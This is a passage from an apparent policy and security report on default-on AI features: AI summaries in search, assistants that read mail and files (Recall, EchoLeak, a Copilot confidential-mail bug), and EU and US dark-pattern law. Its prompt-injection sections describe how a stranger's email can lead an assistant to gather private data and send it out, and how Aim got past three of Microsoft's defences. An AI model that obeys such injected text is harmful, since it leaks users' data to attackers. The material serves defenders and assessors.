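Unrequested summaries can also influence opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had none. Attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect on attitudes was larger when the summary was at the top of the page, but the effects on intentions and policy support were not.

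Summaries that stressed benefits more easily swayed people who knew less about the topic. This suggests that errors may do more damage among people who are least able to spot them, although attitudes showed no such pattern when summaries stressed harms.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how 278 people responded to Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. Whatever participants read first anchored their judgment. Reviews could change an opinion they had formed from the summary, but the summary could not change one they had formed from the reviews. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated the summary's influence on them. A default-on summary at the top of a page is usually what people read first. However, the experiment used products like dog leads and bin bags, and people may be more careful about their health.

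However, Xu, Dash and colleagues also found in several comparisons that people who trusted AI more were more influenced by the summaries. People who choose to turn on an AI feature probably trust AI more than average, so each error might mislead them more easily than it would sceptics who have the feature only because it is on by default.

No published study appears to have tested this by comparing people who asked for a summary with people who received the same summary without asking. Researchers could adapt the design of *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with 4,927 participants. One group was told that generative AI had written the answers they read. Another group read generated answers that looked like ordinary Google snippets, with a statement that AI had not written them. A new version could add a group who had to press a button to get the answer.

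The wording of a search also affects who sees an overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found overviews on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. They suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the topic and rely more on the answer, but they did not test this.

### Weighing errors against benefits

Wider exposure increases a feature's total benefits as well as its errors. If each of the 100 million summaries in the invented example saved five seconds, users would save about 139,000 hours a day. Even if all 30,000 possible failures happened and each wasted an hour of someone's time, the feature would still save far more time than it wasted. But if one failure in a hundred led someone to delay urgent treatment, 300 people a day would be affected, and most people would probably not accept that in exchange for the time saved.

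Benefits may also grow more slowly than errors when a feature is on by default. The people who gain most from the feature are the most likely to turn it on themselves, if they know about it. The users added by the default may therefore gain less on average, while still encountering the model's mistakes.

Agarwal and Sen found that people who could see AI Overviews were no more satisfied with Google than people who could not, and rated the quality of information and the ease of finding it about the same. But the researchers relied on what people said after two weeks and did not measure how long searches took or whether people found the right answer, so they cannot rule out that AI Overviews saved time or increased errors.

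Fewer clicks can mean that the page has already answered people's questions, which search engineers call "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a test in which click figures improved while predicted good abandonment fell, so counting clicks alone would have given too favourable a picture.

AI answers did bring a benefit in one newspaper's site search. In October and November 2024, The Washington Post randomly assigned 37,561 readers to see its search results with or without AI answers above them. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) concludes that the answers spread readers' collective attention across more varied news and increased the information they had in common. The answers drew only on the newspaper's own articles, so the result may not apply to a tool that summarises the whole web.

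To find the net effect, a company could randomly assign users to three versions of the product: one that shows a summary automatically, one that shows it when the user presses a button, and one without summaries. It would then compare how long people took, whether they reached the right answer, and how serious their mistakes were. Comparing the first version with the third would measure the effect of automatic summaries against ordinary search, which has errors of its own. Comparing the first with the second would measure the effect of showing summaries by default. If people did equally well with the button, the company could provide the same benefit while showing far fewer summaries.

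Outside researchers could use this experiment to measure common errors, but not rare ones. Agarwal and Sen's two main groups made about 29,000 searches that triggered an overview, roughly half of them in the group that could see it. In that group, a failure that happened 3 times in 10,000 would have appeared only four or five times. Google has enough users to detect such failures. Researchers without that access could concentrate on dangerous topics, have doctors grade both the overview and the top ordinary results for the same questions, and weight the grades by how often people ask each question.

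## Assessing assistants that read private mail and files

The exposure calculation treats failures as accidents that happen at a steady rate. An assistant that reads private mail also has to withstand deliberate attacks. If one email in a million would make it leak data, an attacker can look for that email and send it to thousands of people.

If a filter blocks 99% of malicious emails, an attacker who tries 100 different versions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100), assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker with access to the same product can often run these trials on their own account, then send other people only the version that worked. The filter may be useless against that version, regardless of its average score.

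### How prompt injection works

In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that an AI system will treat as an instruction. When a user asks an assistant about their mail, the software finds relevant messages and passes them to a language model along with the question and the maker's instructions. The model receives all of this as text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only read. A stranger can therefore influence what the assistant does by sending an email, without the user's password or access to their computer.

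Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, contrast this with older attacks on databases, which programmers can prevent by checking that input follows a strict format. Ordinary language has no such format, and people can phrase an instruction in endless ways.

An attacker can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant has three things, which Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from the attacker, and a way to send data out. Without a way to send data out, an assistant that reads mail from strangers might still give a misleading summary, but it could not deliver the user's files to the attacker.

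A default-on assistant can expose people who never use it. If it summarises mail automatically, it processes a stranger's message even when the user ignores the summary. Someone who has refused AI can also have their data exposed through a colleague, because every team member's assistant can read the documents shared with the team. A default also gives millions of people the same setup, so attackers gain more from finding an attack that works.

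### Recall, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computer with a chip for running AI. Recall regularly saves screenshots, and AI on the computer makes them searchable so users can find something they remember seeing. Microsoft first presented Recall as on by default, according to a timeline by the blogger Voss.

ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reported that early versions of Recall stored passwords and financial information in unsecured text files. Alexander Hagenah, a Swiss security specialist, released a tool called TotalRecall that could extract what Recall had recorded. An attacker would need to get into the computer or run malicious software on it, so this was not prompt injection. No theft from this version is known, and Microsoft withdrew it before the planned public release.

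In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft announced that Recall would now be off unless the user turned it on. It would decrypt the pictures only after the user signed in with Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in by face, fingerprint or PIN. An employer's administrator could prevent staff from saving pictures but could not turn saving on for them. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft limited Recall to its volunteer testers. It reached the public in April 2025 as an opt-in feature.

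In 2026 Hagenah released TotalRecall Reloaded. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* explains that he now faulted what happens to the data after the user signs in, and no longer the encrypted store. Malicious software running under an ordinary user account could copy the screenshots at that point (GeekWire, 2026). Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks* reported Microsoft's reply that this was expected behaviour and not a vulnerability.

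Microsoft's position has some merit, because malicious software on someone's account can already read many of their files. Recall may not make a break-in easier, but it gives an intruder much more to take, because most computers don't hold a searchable record of everything that has been on the screen, including other people's messages. GeekWire also reported that criminals had written code to copy Recall's screenshots, but it named no victims.

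Other people still have limited control over what Recall records. A user can exclude a messaging app, but the people writing to that user cannot. In 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that Recall's security had improved but that apps had no way to opt out of being recorded, according to Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows*.

GeekWire estimated that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall in April 2026. Huculak (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that by October Microsoft was testing a different app, Project Pantheon, which saves only what the user selects and does not record the screen automatically.

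### EchoLeak, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which employers pay for, answers an employee's questions using the mail, chats and files they can open. Once an employer had enabled it, its default configuration also let it draw on email from outside the organisation. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, that configuration had very likely put organisations using Copilot at risk.

Aim, a security company, discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions disguised as ordinary business text. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, Copilot could follow the instructions and collect private information. It could then put that information in its answer in a form that made the employee's software send it to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

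Aim found ways past three of Microsoft's defences: a filter for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule limiting which websites the software could contact.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from an AI product in real use, but researchers only showed that this was possible, and nobody is known to have used the flaw to steal data.

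*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a malicious email could make Copilot take information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The victim had to click the link, whereas EchoLeak required no click. In Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) warned that other assistants that retrieve documents might have similar weaknesses.

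EchoLeak still depended on the employee using Copilot, so someone who had it but never asked it anything was not exposed through their own account. An assistant that summarises mail automatically lacks this protection, although whether it could leak anything depends on what else it can access and where it can send data.

Reddy and Gujral compared possible defences using published accounts, without running experiments. They predicted that strict limits on outgoing connections would stop the leak, but did not expect labelling outside text as untrusted to be enough by itself.

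A more direct defence is to keep outside mail away from the assistant. Microsoft began previewing such a control in 2026. It stops Copilot from using any message from a domain the organisation has not listed as its own, according to Office365ITPros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026). The control is off by default, and Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* gives February 2027 as the planned date for general release. It makes Copilot less useful to a sales team, whose most important mail comes from outside.

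### The confidential-mail error, 2026

Employers can label mail "Confidential" and create a rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. Until an administrator creates that rule, Copilot defaults to using whatever the employee can open, including labeled mail.

In January 2026 a coding error let Copilot Chat, the assistant's chat feature, use confidential messages in people's Sent Items and Drafts folders at some organisations that had written a rule to prevent this. No attacker was involved. Customers first reported the error on 21 January, and Microsoft notified administrators on 3 February, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). A week later Microsoft said that a fix was reaching its servers.

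In its defence, Microsoft told ITPro, for *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is a fair point about leaks between people, since the messages were in the employee's own folders, but these customers had also wanted to keep the text away from the AI. TechRadar pointed out in *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* that sent messages often quote earlier ones, so Copilot could probably read what other people had written too.

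No report has identified anyone harmed by the error. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* noted that Microsoft had not said how many customers the error affected.

An administrator can easily test for this kind of error. After the fix arrived, Office365ITPros sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot found the message but would not disclose its contents. As Office365ITPros remarked, it seems Microsoft could easily have tested the Sent Items folder before release.

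### When the assistant can also act

If an assistant can click, type and send, an injected instruction could make it delete a file or install a program, as well as reveal private information. An assistant that can send email can also send data out, so it may complete Willison's trifecta without any technical trick.

Microsoft has been more cautious with functions that take actions than with those that only read. Its support page *Experimental Agentic Features*, last updated in December 2025, describes a Windows setting that lets AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for the user, work in a separate account on the computer. The setting is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on. Microsoft warns that malicious content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead to stolen data or malware. An earlier, blunter wording, quoted in Windows Central's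 *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*, told people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications".

The Windows setting for AI agents is off by default, but once an administrator enables it, it applies to everyone who uses the computer, so a parent can switch it on for family members who haven't chosen it. Agents can then ask to read and change files in six folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. In newer test versions, Windows asks the user before granting this access, and the user can choose to allow it always, never allow it or be asked every time. Users who choose "always" to avoid repeated prompts lose the chance to refuse individual requests.

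By October 2026 Microsoft had added Execution Containers, which limit the files, apps and network connections an agent can reach (Claessens (2026), in *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*). That month its head of security, Hayete Gallot, wrote that "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted" (quoted in Windows Central, *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security*). Besides prompt injection, she warned that agents may not behave as intended even when nobody has attacked them. In November Microsoft demonstrated an unreleased Copilot feature that diagnoses and repairs faults on a Windows computer (Allan (2026), in *Hey Copilot, Outlook.com isn't working. Can you fix that?*).

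Browsers are a harder case because they are built to load pages written by strangers and send data to websites. A browser agent may also be able to act on any site where the user is logged in, such as a bank or an email account. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, its head of security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that prompt injection was still unsolved. An assessor should check whether a browser's agent runs only after the user starts it.

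A cautious default may also end with the preview. Copilot in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, was due to change from opt-in to opt-out for licensed customers in June 2026, according to *What's on by default, and how to turn it off* (2026), by the anonymous tracker Anti-AI AI Club.

### What the makers' defences cover

Companies most readily cite permission checks as their defence. Microsoft explains that Copilot works with the permissions of the person asking, so it cannot show employees files they have no right to open. These checks would not have prevented any of the three failures above, because EchoLeak used the victim's own access, the confidential messages belonged to the people asking about them, and the tool that copied Recall's pictures ran under the user's account.

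Filters catch known attacks and make new ones harder, but EchoLeak shows that several filters can fail together. Rules that exclude sensitive material have gaps even when they work as designed. Microsoft's rule for labelled content does not cover mail sent before 2025, calendar invitations, or files stored outside its two cloud storage services. A separate rule checks what employees type for sensitive information such as card numbers, but it cannot scan files they upload with their questions.

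Local processing keeps data off the company's servers, which addresses one of the main privacy objections to Recall. It does not protect against someone who already controls the device, and it may cover only part of a product. Apple summarizes notifications on the device, for example, but EFF found that WhatsApp messages dictated to Siri go to Apple's servers.

### Four questions for an assessor

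1. What data can the assistant reach? NHS England advises health organisations adopting Copilot to establish exactly which data it could use. The answer depends on what each account can open, which may be far more than its owner remembers. Put a harmless invented phrase in an old email, a draft, a calendar invitation and a shared folder, then ask the assistant about each one. Where a rule should block the content, check the list of sources too, because Microsoft's rule can leave an excluded item's name there.

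2. What outside text does it read? List every route by which a stranger's words could arrive, including mail, shared documents, invitations and web pages. For each, find out whether the assistant reads the text automatically or only when the user asks, and whether an administrator can exclude it. Blocking outside email does not help against a malicious web page.

3. Where can it send anything? Include links and images in its answers and searches it makes on the web, as well as messages and actions. The company should be able to say which of these need the user's approval and who has tested the limits. If the assistant also has private data and reads outside text, removing one of the three is safer than relying on a filter.

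4. Does turning it off remove the access, or only the button? On Android, EFF describes separate controls for Gemini's saved history, its access to other apps, and its access to notifications, so a user who turns off the history has not withdrawn the rest. Turning off the Windows setting for agents does withdraw their access to the six folders. With Recall, a user who stops saving new pictures should also delete the old ones.

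## Judging a default against dark-pattern rules

Under consumer law in the European Union and the United States, switching a feature on by default is not unlawful in itself. It can become unlawful if the company also misleads people about the feature, makes it hard to refuse, or keeps pressing people who have already refused. The clearest exception is that companies generally can't use a default to charge people for something extra. Privacy law may also require consent, as the GDPR sometimes does.

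Dark patterns are interface designs that steer, deceive or wear down users into choices they would not otherwise make. Many lists of dark patterns include preselection, in which the company's preferred option is already chosen for the user. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act*, a law firm's summary of a 2025 EU consultation, gives a slightly different example, "emphasizing pre-selected options". Under that wording, the design must both preselect an option and push users towards it.

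### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's general law on how businesses treat consumers. It applies to any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever the trader is based. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, calls it a "safety net" in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* because it covers every sector, while newer laws on platforms and AI have a limited scope.

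An annex to the directive lists practices that are always unfair, and switching on a free feature is not among them. For any other practice, a regulator has to show that it misleads consumers, puts aggressive pressure on them, or falls below the standard of care expected of a trader. The practice must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a "transactional decision", such as buying or cancelling, that they would not otherwise have made.

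The closest precedent is *Wind Tre*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2018. Two Italian phone companies had sold SIM cards with voicemail and mobile internet already switched on. They charged for these services unless customers had them turned off, and Italy's competition authority found that the companies had not told customers enough. The court held that selling such cards without informing buyers was a practice listed in the annex, because the companies were demanding payment for something the customer had never ordered. The option to turn the services off made no difference, because customers who didn't know about the services had not chosen them.

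The charge was essential to that case, so someone who objects to a free AI summary cannot rely on *Wind Tre*. The case would be more relevant if a company added AI to a subscription and raised the price, as in the disputes over Microsoft 365. Another EU law, the Consumer Rights Directive, lets consumers recover an extra payment if the trader inferred their agreement from a default option, such as a pre-ticked box.

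With a free feature, a regulator first has to identify the decision that the default changed. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats continued use of a service as a transactional decision, but it does not bind the courts. The regulator must then show that the default was likely to affect that decision. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, but still required proof that the particular practice was likely to distort their behaviour. Research on the default effect would be relevant evidence, though an average effect measured in other products would probably not be enough.

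A misleading notice is easier to challenge. Suppose a company describes an update as "a smarter inbox" without mentioning that software will now read every message to produce summaries. A regulator could argue that the company left out information people needed. But the company might be able to answer the complaint by rewriting the notice while keeping the default.

The directive protects people only when they act as consumers. An employee whose office email starts summarising client messages usually can't rely on it, and a school that buys software is not a consumer either.

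### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, and the AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) notes that EU law had no official definition of dark patterns beyond online platforms. For platforms, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Recital 67 gives the example of default settings that are very difficult to change. The difficulty of changing a setting therefore counts against the company more than the fact that it was on by default.

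Article 25 of the DSA applies only to online platforms, which excludes most of the products that have added AI by default. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores material for its users and spreads it to the public, as social networks and app stores do. Email, operating systems and word processors don't fit this definition. Search engines are a separate category under the DSA, so a regulator cannot use Article 25 against AI Overviews in Google Search.

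Article 25(2) also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers. Those two laws govern so much of what companies do to consumers that Article 25 would apply to very little if the exclusion were read broadly.

Even so, a court has applied it to a setting that would not stay changed. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed that does not depend on profiling, but the apps went back to the profiled feed when people closed or left the page. In October 2025, in urgent proceedings started by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam found that this interfered with users' free choice and ordered Meta to preserve their selection. Meta said it would appeal. The court did not require Meta to make the other feed the default. A social network's AI assistant would raise a similar problem if it came back each time a user refused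 it.

The AI Act has no rule on whether a feature may be on by default. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That could cover a chatbot that manipulates its users, but probably not an unwanted email summary. Article 50 affects how a feature is labelled, because it requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

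### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It would keep the substance of the old rules and add new ones, including rules on dark patterns and addictive design. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions and can change any part of it.

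Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from running online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this resembles Article 25 of the DSA but applies to every trader with an online interface. It would cover the consumer versions of Gmail, Windows, iOS and Google Search. If Apple did turn AI features back on for people who had disabled them, as Dormann reported of iOS 27, a regulator could examine that under Article 10 without showing that an operating system is a platform.

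A regulator would still need to show that the particular interface was likely to manipulate people or distort their behaviour. The proposal would remove that requirement for ten specific designs by listing them in a new part of Annex I and banning them in all circumstances.

Two days before publication, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported that the list included fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) relayed more of Euronews' examples, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. After publication, Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) added deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

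If these descriptions are right, the list covers at least one form of preselection, that of add-ons. An add-on usually means something people buy with a main product, such as insurance with a plane ticket. A free summariser that starts after an update is not obviously one. Whether the entry covers it would depend on the annex's exact wording, which a company should check before treating a free default as safe or banned. The entries on complicated refusals and repeated prompts look more likely to affect AI features, because they concern what happens when people try to refuse.

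Article 10(3) would let the Commission add designs to this part of the annex without a new law. The Commission could therefore later add a free default that the original list did not cover. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, since unfair practices outside digital interfaces also change. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a legal dispute over the power, because the EU treaties reserve a law's essential elements for the legislature.

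Article 3(3) would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, a view that until now has rested on interpretation. A regulator would not have to find a purchase before acting against the design of a free product, but it would still have to connect the design to the decision to continue. For example, someone who keeps using their email after summaries appear would probably have kept using it anyway. The provision fits better where the default keeps people in an app longer than they intended.

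### Off switches for addictive features

Article 17, on addictive design, is the proposal's most direct rule on refusing a feature. According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety online, are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of EU legislation.

Article 17 would require services to let users disable features that encourage compulsive use, whether the company designed them for that purpose or could reasonably have foreseen the effect. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. A chatbot that keeps prompting users to continue the conversation might qualify, but a tool that shortens emails probably would not, because it is meant to reduce the time people spend on email.

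The Commission considered a stricter rule that would have turned off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this in its impact assessment, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports another reason, given by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy. She accepted that addictive design can harm adults, but said that many like some of these features, such as the streaks that encourage them to exercise or learn a language. Adults should have a choice, she said, and the option to turn the features off must be "very visible".

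Virkkunen's example supports giving users a choice, but it does not settle whether streaks should be on or off by default. If they were off, a person who likes them could turn them on, provided they knew the feature existed.

The Commission's proposals also include default-off rules for minors. Paid virtual currencies in games would be disabled by default for them and need a parent's approval, and the KIDS Act would ban addictive features for children. The Commission was therefore willing to regulate defaults but chose not to do so for adults.

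In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, said that features that encourage people to spend time or money should be off until the user explicitly chooses them, with a single, clearly visible way to turn them off again. In *A fair digital future at risk*, EDRi extended the demand for explicit consent to data-intensive features such as tracking. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, also wants addictive features off by default and objects to leaving it to users to turn them off.

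Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured opt-in. This weakens the claim that people want these features on by default, but it does not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and the figure leaves out those who opposed action. For example, if three-quarters of all respondents had supported action, 58% of them would be about 44% of the total.

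She also asks whether a company could use its off switch as a defence. Some addictive features may already be manipulative under Article 10, and she wants the law to make clear that offering an opt-out does not excuse them. Article 29 partly addresses this. Sibony and colleagues summarise it as a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, so a company could not meet Article 17 with a switch that nobody can find. But Article 29 does not settle whether a feature with an easily found switch can still be unlawful.

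Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the European Parliament, fears that the off switches will turn into another "stupid cookie banner", with every site asking which addictive features the visitor accepts. She also called the opt-out approach a historic mistake that the technology companies had wanted. The comparison is awkward for supporters of opt-in, because companies show cookie banners to get the consent that an opt-in rule requires. If features had to be off by default, companies would have a similar reason to keep asking. A default-off rule would therefore work best with a limit on repeated requests, which the blacklist may provide.

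The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, rejects the category. Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, argued in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission had confused addiction with attention. He said a test of "excessive" use might also cover books and television. This is a good argument for a more precise definition but a weaker one against an off switch, since a person without a disorder may reasonably want to stop videos from playing automatically.

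BEUC supports the proposal overall. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had asked for more, including a duty on businesses to build in fairness "by design and by default". Such a duty would let a regulator examine a default setting directly, even if the company described it honestly and made it easy to change.

### Fines and timetable

National authorities currently enforce EU consumer law. Kitson (2026), in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, reported that a companion proposal would for the first time let the Commission itself investigate and fine companies in large cross-border cases. Its fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities act together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

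The Commission could fine a company with €100 billion in worldwide turnover up to €6 billion. If €10 billion of that turnover came from the countries concerned, a national limit of 4% would cap the fine at €400 million.

The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls short for a law that could require interface changes across the consumer internet. If the Parliament and Council agreed on it in late 2027, companies would have until late 2028 to comply. Until then, misleading or aggressive designs are still unlawful under the existing directive.

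### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on dark patterns. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. A small harm to a very large number of people can count as substantial. An off switch helps the company argue that consumers can reasonably avoid the injury, but only if they have a reason to look for the switch.

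The FTC applied both tests to a default setting in its case against the television maker Vizio. Vizio sold sets that recorded what people watched and passed the data to other companies. It also added the recording software to older sets through an update. The setting that controlled this, "Smart Interactivity", was on by default, and its description mentioned programme offers and suggestions but not the recording. The FTC alleged that this was both deceptive and unfair, and in 2017 Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle with the FTC and the state of New Jersey.

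The Vizio case closely resembles that of an AI feature that has a vague name and starts reading private material after an update. It is a weaker precedent for a feature the company explains well. The case was settled, so no court ruled on defaults. Maureen Ohlhausen, who then led the FTC, supported the settlement but asked for closer study of what counts as substantial injury when a company collects personal information.

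In 2022 FTC staff published *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a report on designs that trick or trap consumers. It lists preselection and nagging as dark patterns, and advises companies to avoid defaults that collect or use personal information in ways people would not expect. The report describes the staff's view and creates no new offence, so the FTC must still prove deception or unfairness in each case.

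The FTC also wrote a rule in 2024 for "negative options", offers in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. The "click to cancel" rule would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the costs and alternatives. The court did not decide that the requirement was unreasonable. The rule would have applied to a paid AI subscription but not to a free feature in an existing product.

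The FTC could still act under an older law on online subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly, get express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The FTC used it against Amazon, alleging that the company had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. According to the FTC, cancelling on a computer had taken at least six clicks across four pages.

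In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in customer refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The amount shows how expensive obstruction can be, but the case depended on customers being charged. A company that offers AI summaries for free can have an equally frustrating menu and face much less risk under the same law.

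No FTC case announced in 2026 appears to rest solely on an AI feature being on by default. Private plaintiffs have brought the notable challenges, based largely on concerns about privacy and children. These plaintiffs include the Gmail users in *Thele* and the parents suing Google in Texas.

### California's rule on symmetrical choices

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent. The state's regulations also require symmetry in certain privacy choices, meaning that a more private option must not take longer or be harder to choose than a less private one. A screen that asks people to allow the sale of their data and offers only "Yes" and "Ask me later" fails this test because it gives them no way to refuse.

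The state's privacy agency applied the rule to Honda in March 2025. Honda's cookie tool let visitors accept advertising cookies in one step but required two to refuse them. This was one of several violations behind a $632,500 fine. A short refusal process may therefore still break the rule if accepting takes fewer steps.

California's symmetry rule applies only to requests people make under the state's privacy law, such as opting out of the sale of their data, and to situations in which a company needs consent. The state generally allows companies to process personal information without asking first.

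Email is a harder case for the company. The law treats the contents of a person's mail as sensitive information unless the business is the intended recipient. The regulations also require consent if a company uses personal information in a way that consumers wouldn't reasonably expect, or that is otherwise incompatible with why it was collected. A person who signed up for email ten years ago may not expect a language model to process all their messages. But the company could reply that summaries are now an ordinary part of email, an argument that gets easier to make as providers switch them on by default more often.

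### A summariser under five laws

Suppose a free email service installs an update that starts summarising every message for its adult users. A notice truthfully explains what the feature does. Turning the feature on takes one tap, but turning it off takes three steps through a clearly labelled menu. Once a month, the service prompts people who have turned it off to turn it back on. The table gives the likely position of each element.

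| Law | On after an update | Three steps to turn off | Monthly prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Unlikely to be unlawful without proof that it changes consumers' decisions | Probably lawful | Possibly unlawful, as persistent or aggressive pressure |
| DSA, Article 25 | Not covered, because email is not an online platform | Not covered | Not covered |
| Digital Fairness Act, as proposed | Possibly unlawful under the general ban in Article 10 | Probably lawful, unless the steps are deliberately complicated | Probably unlawful, if the blacklist covers such prompts |
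| FTC Act, Section 5 | Unlawful only with substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid, and that benefits don't outweigh | Relevant to whether people can avoid the injury | Probably lawful by itself |
| California's privacy rules | Unlawful without consent if people would not reasonably expect this use of their mail | Unlawful if the choice requires symmetry, since accepting takes one tap | Restricted after some privacy opt-outs |

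Under the restriction in the last cell, a company must wait at least 12 months before asking a person to change their mind after they have opted out of the sale or sharing of their data or limited the use of sensitive information. Refusing AI summaries does not necessarily start that waiting period.

Small changes to the example would matter more than the default itself. If the notice said only "enjoy a smarter inbox", it could be a misleading omission in Europe and deceptive in the United States. If the company charged for summaries after a month without getting express consent, the EU rules on unsolicited services and the US online subscription law would apply. If the feature appeared on a social network, Article 25 of the DSA could be relevant, particularly to the prompt, because it lists repeated requests among the subjects on which the Commission may issue guidelines.

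The company could remove much of the risk without changing the default by dropping the monthly prompt and putting a one-tap "turn off" button beside each summary. These changes would address most complaints about obstruction and pressure, but they wouldn't satisfy a privacy regulator who believes the company needed consent before it read the first message.

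## Checking bundled prices and competition law

Consumer law has more force when a company charges for the feature it has switched on. Microsoft added Copilot to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, its home subscriptions to Word, Excel and other office programs. It raised the prices and moved existing subscribers to the more expensive plans unless they acted. Australia's consumer regulator has taken Microsoft to court over how it explained the change, and the British and Italian authorities are investigating.

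Competition law can apply even when the AI costs nothing extra, because the test is whether a powerful company is using one product to force another on its customers and keep rivals out.

### The Australian case against Microsoft

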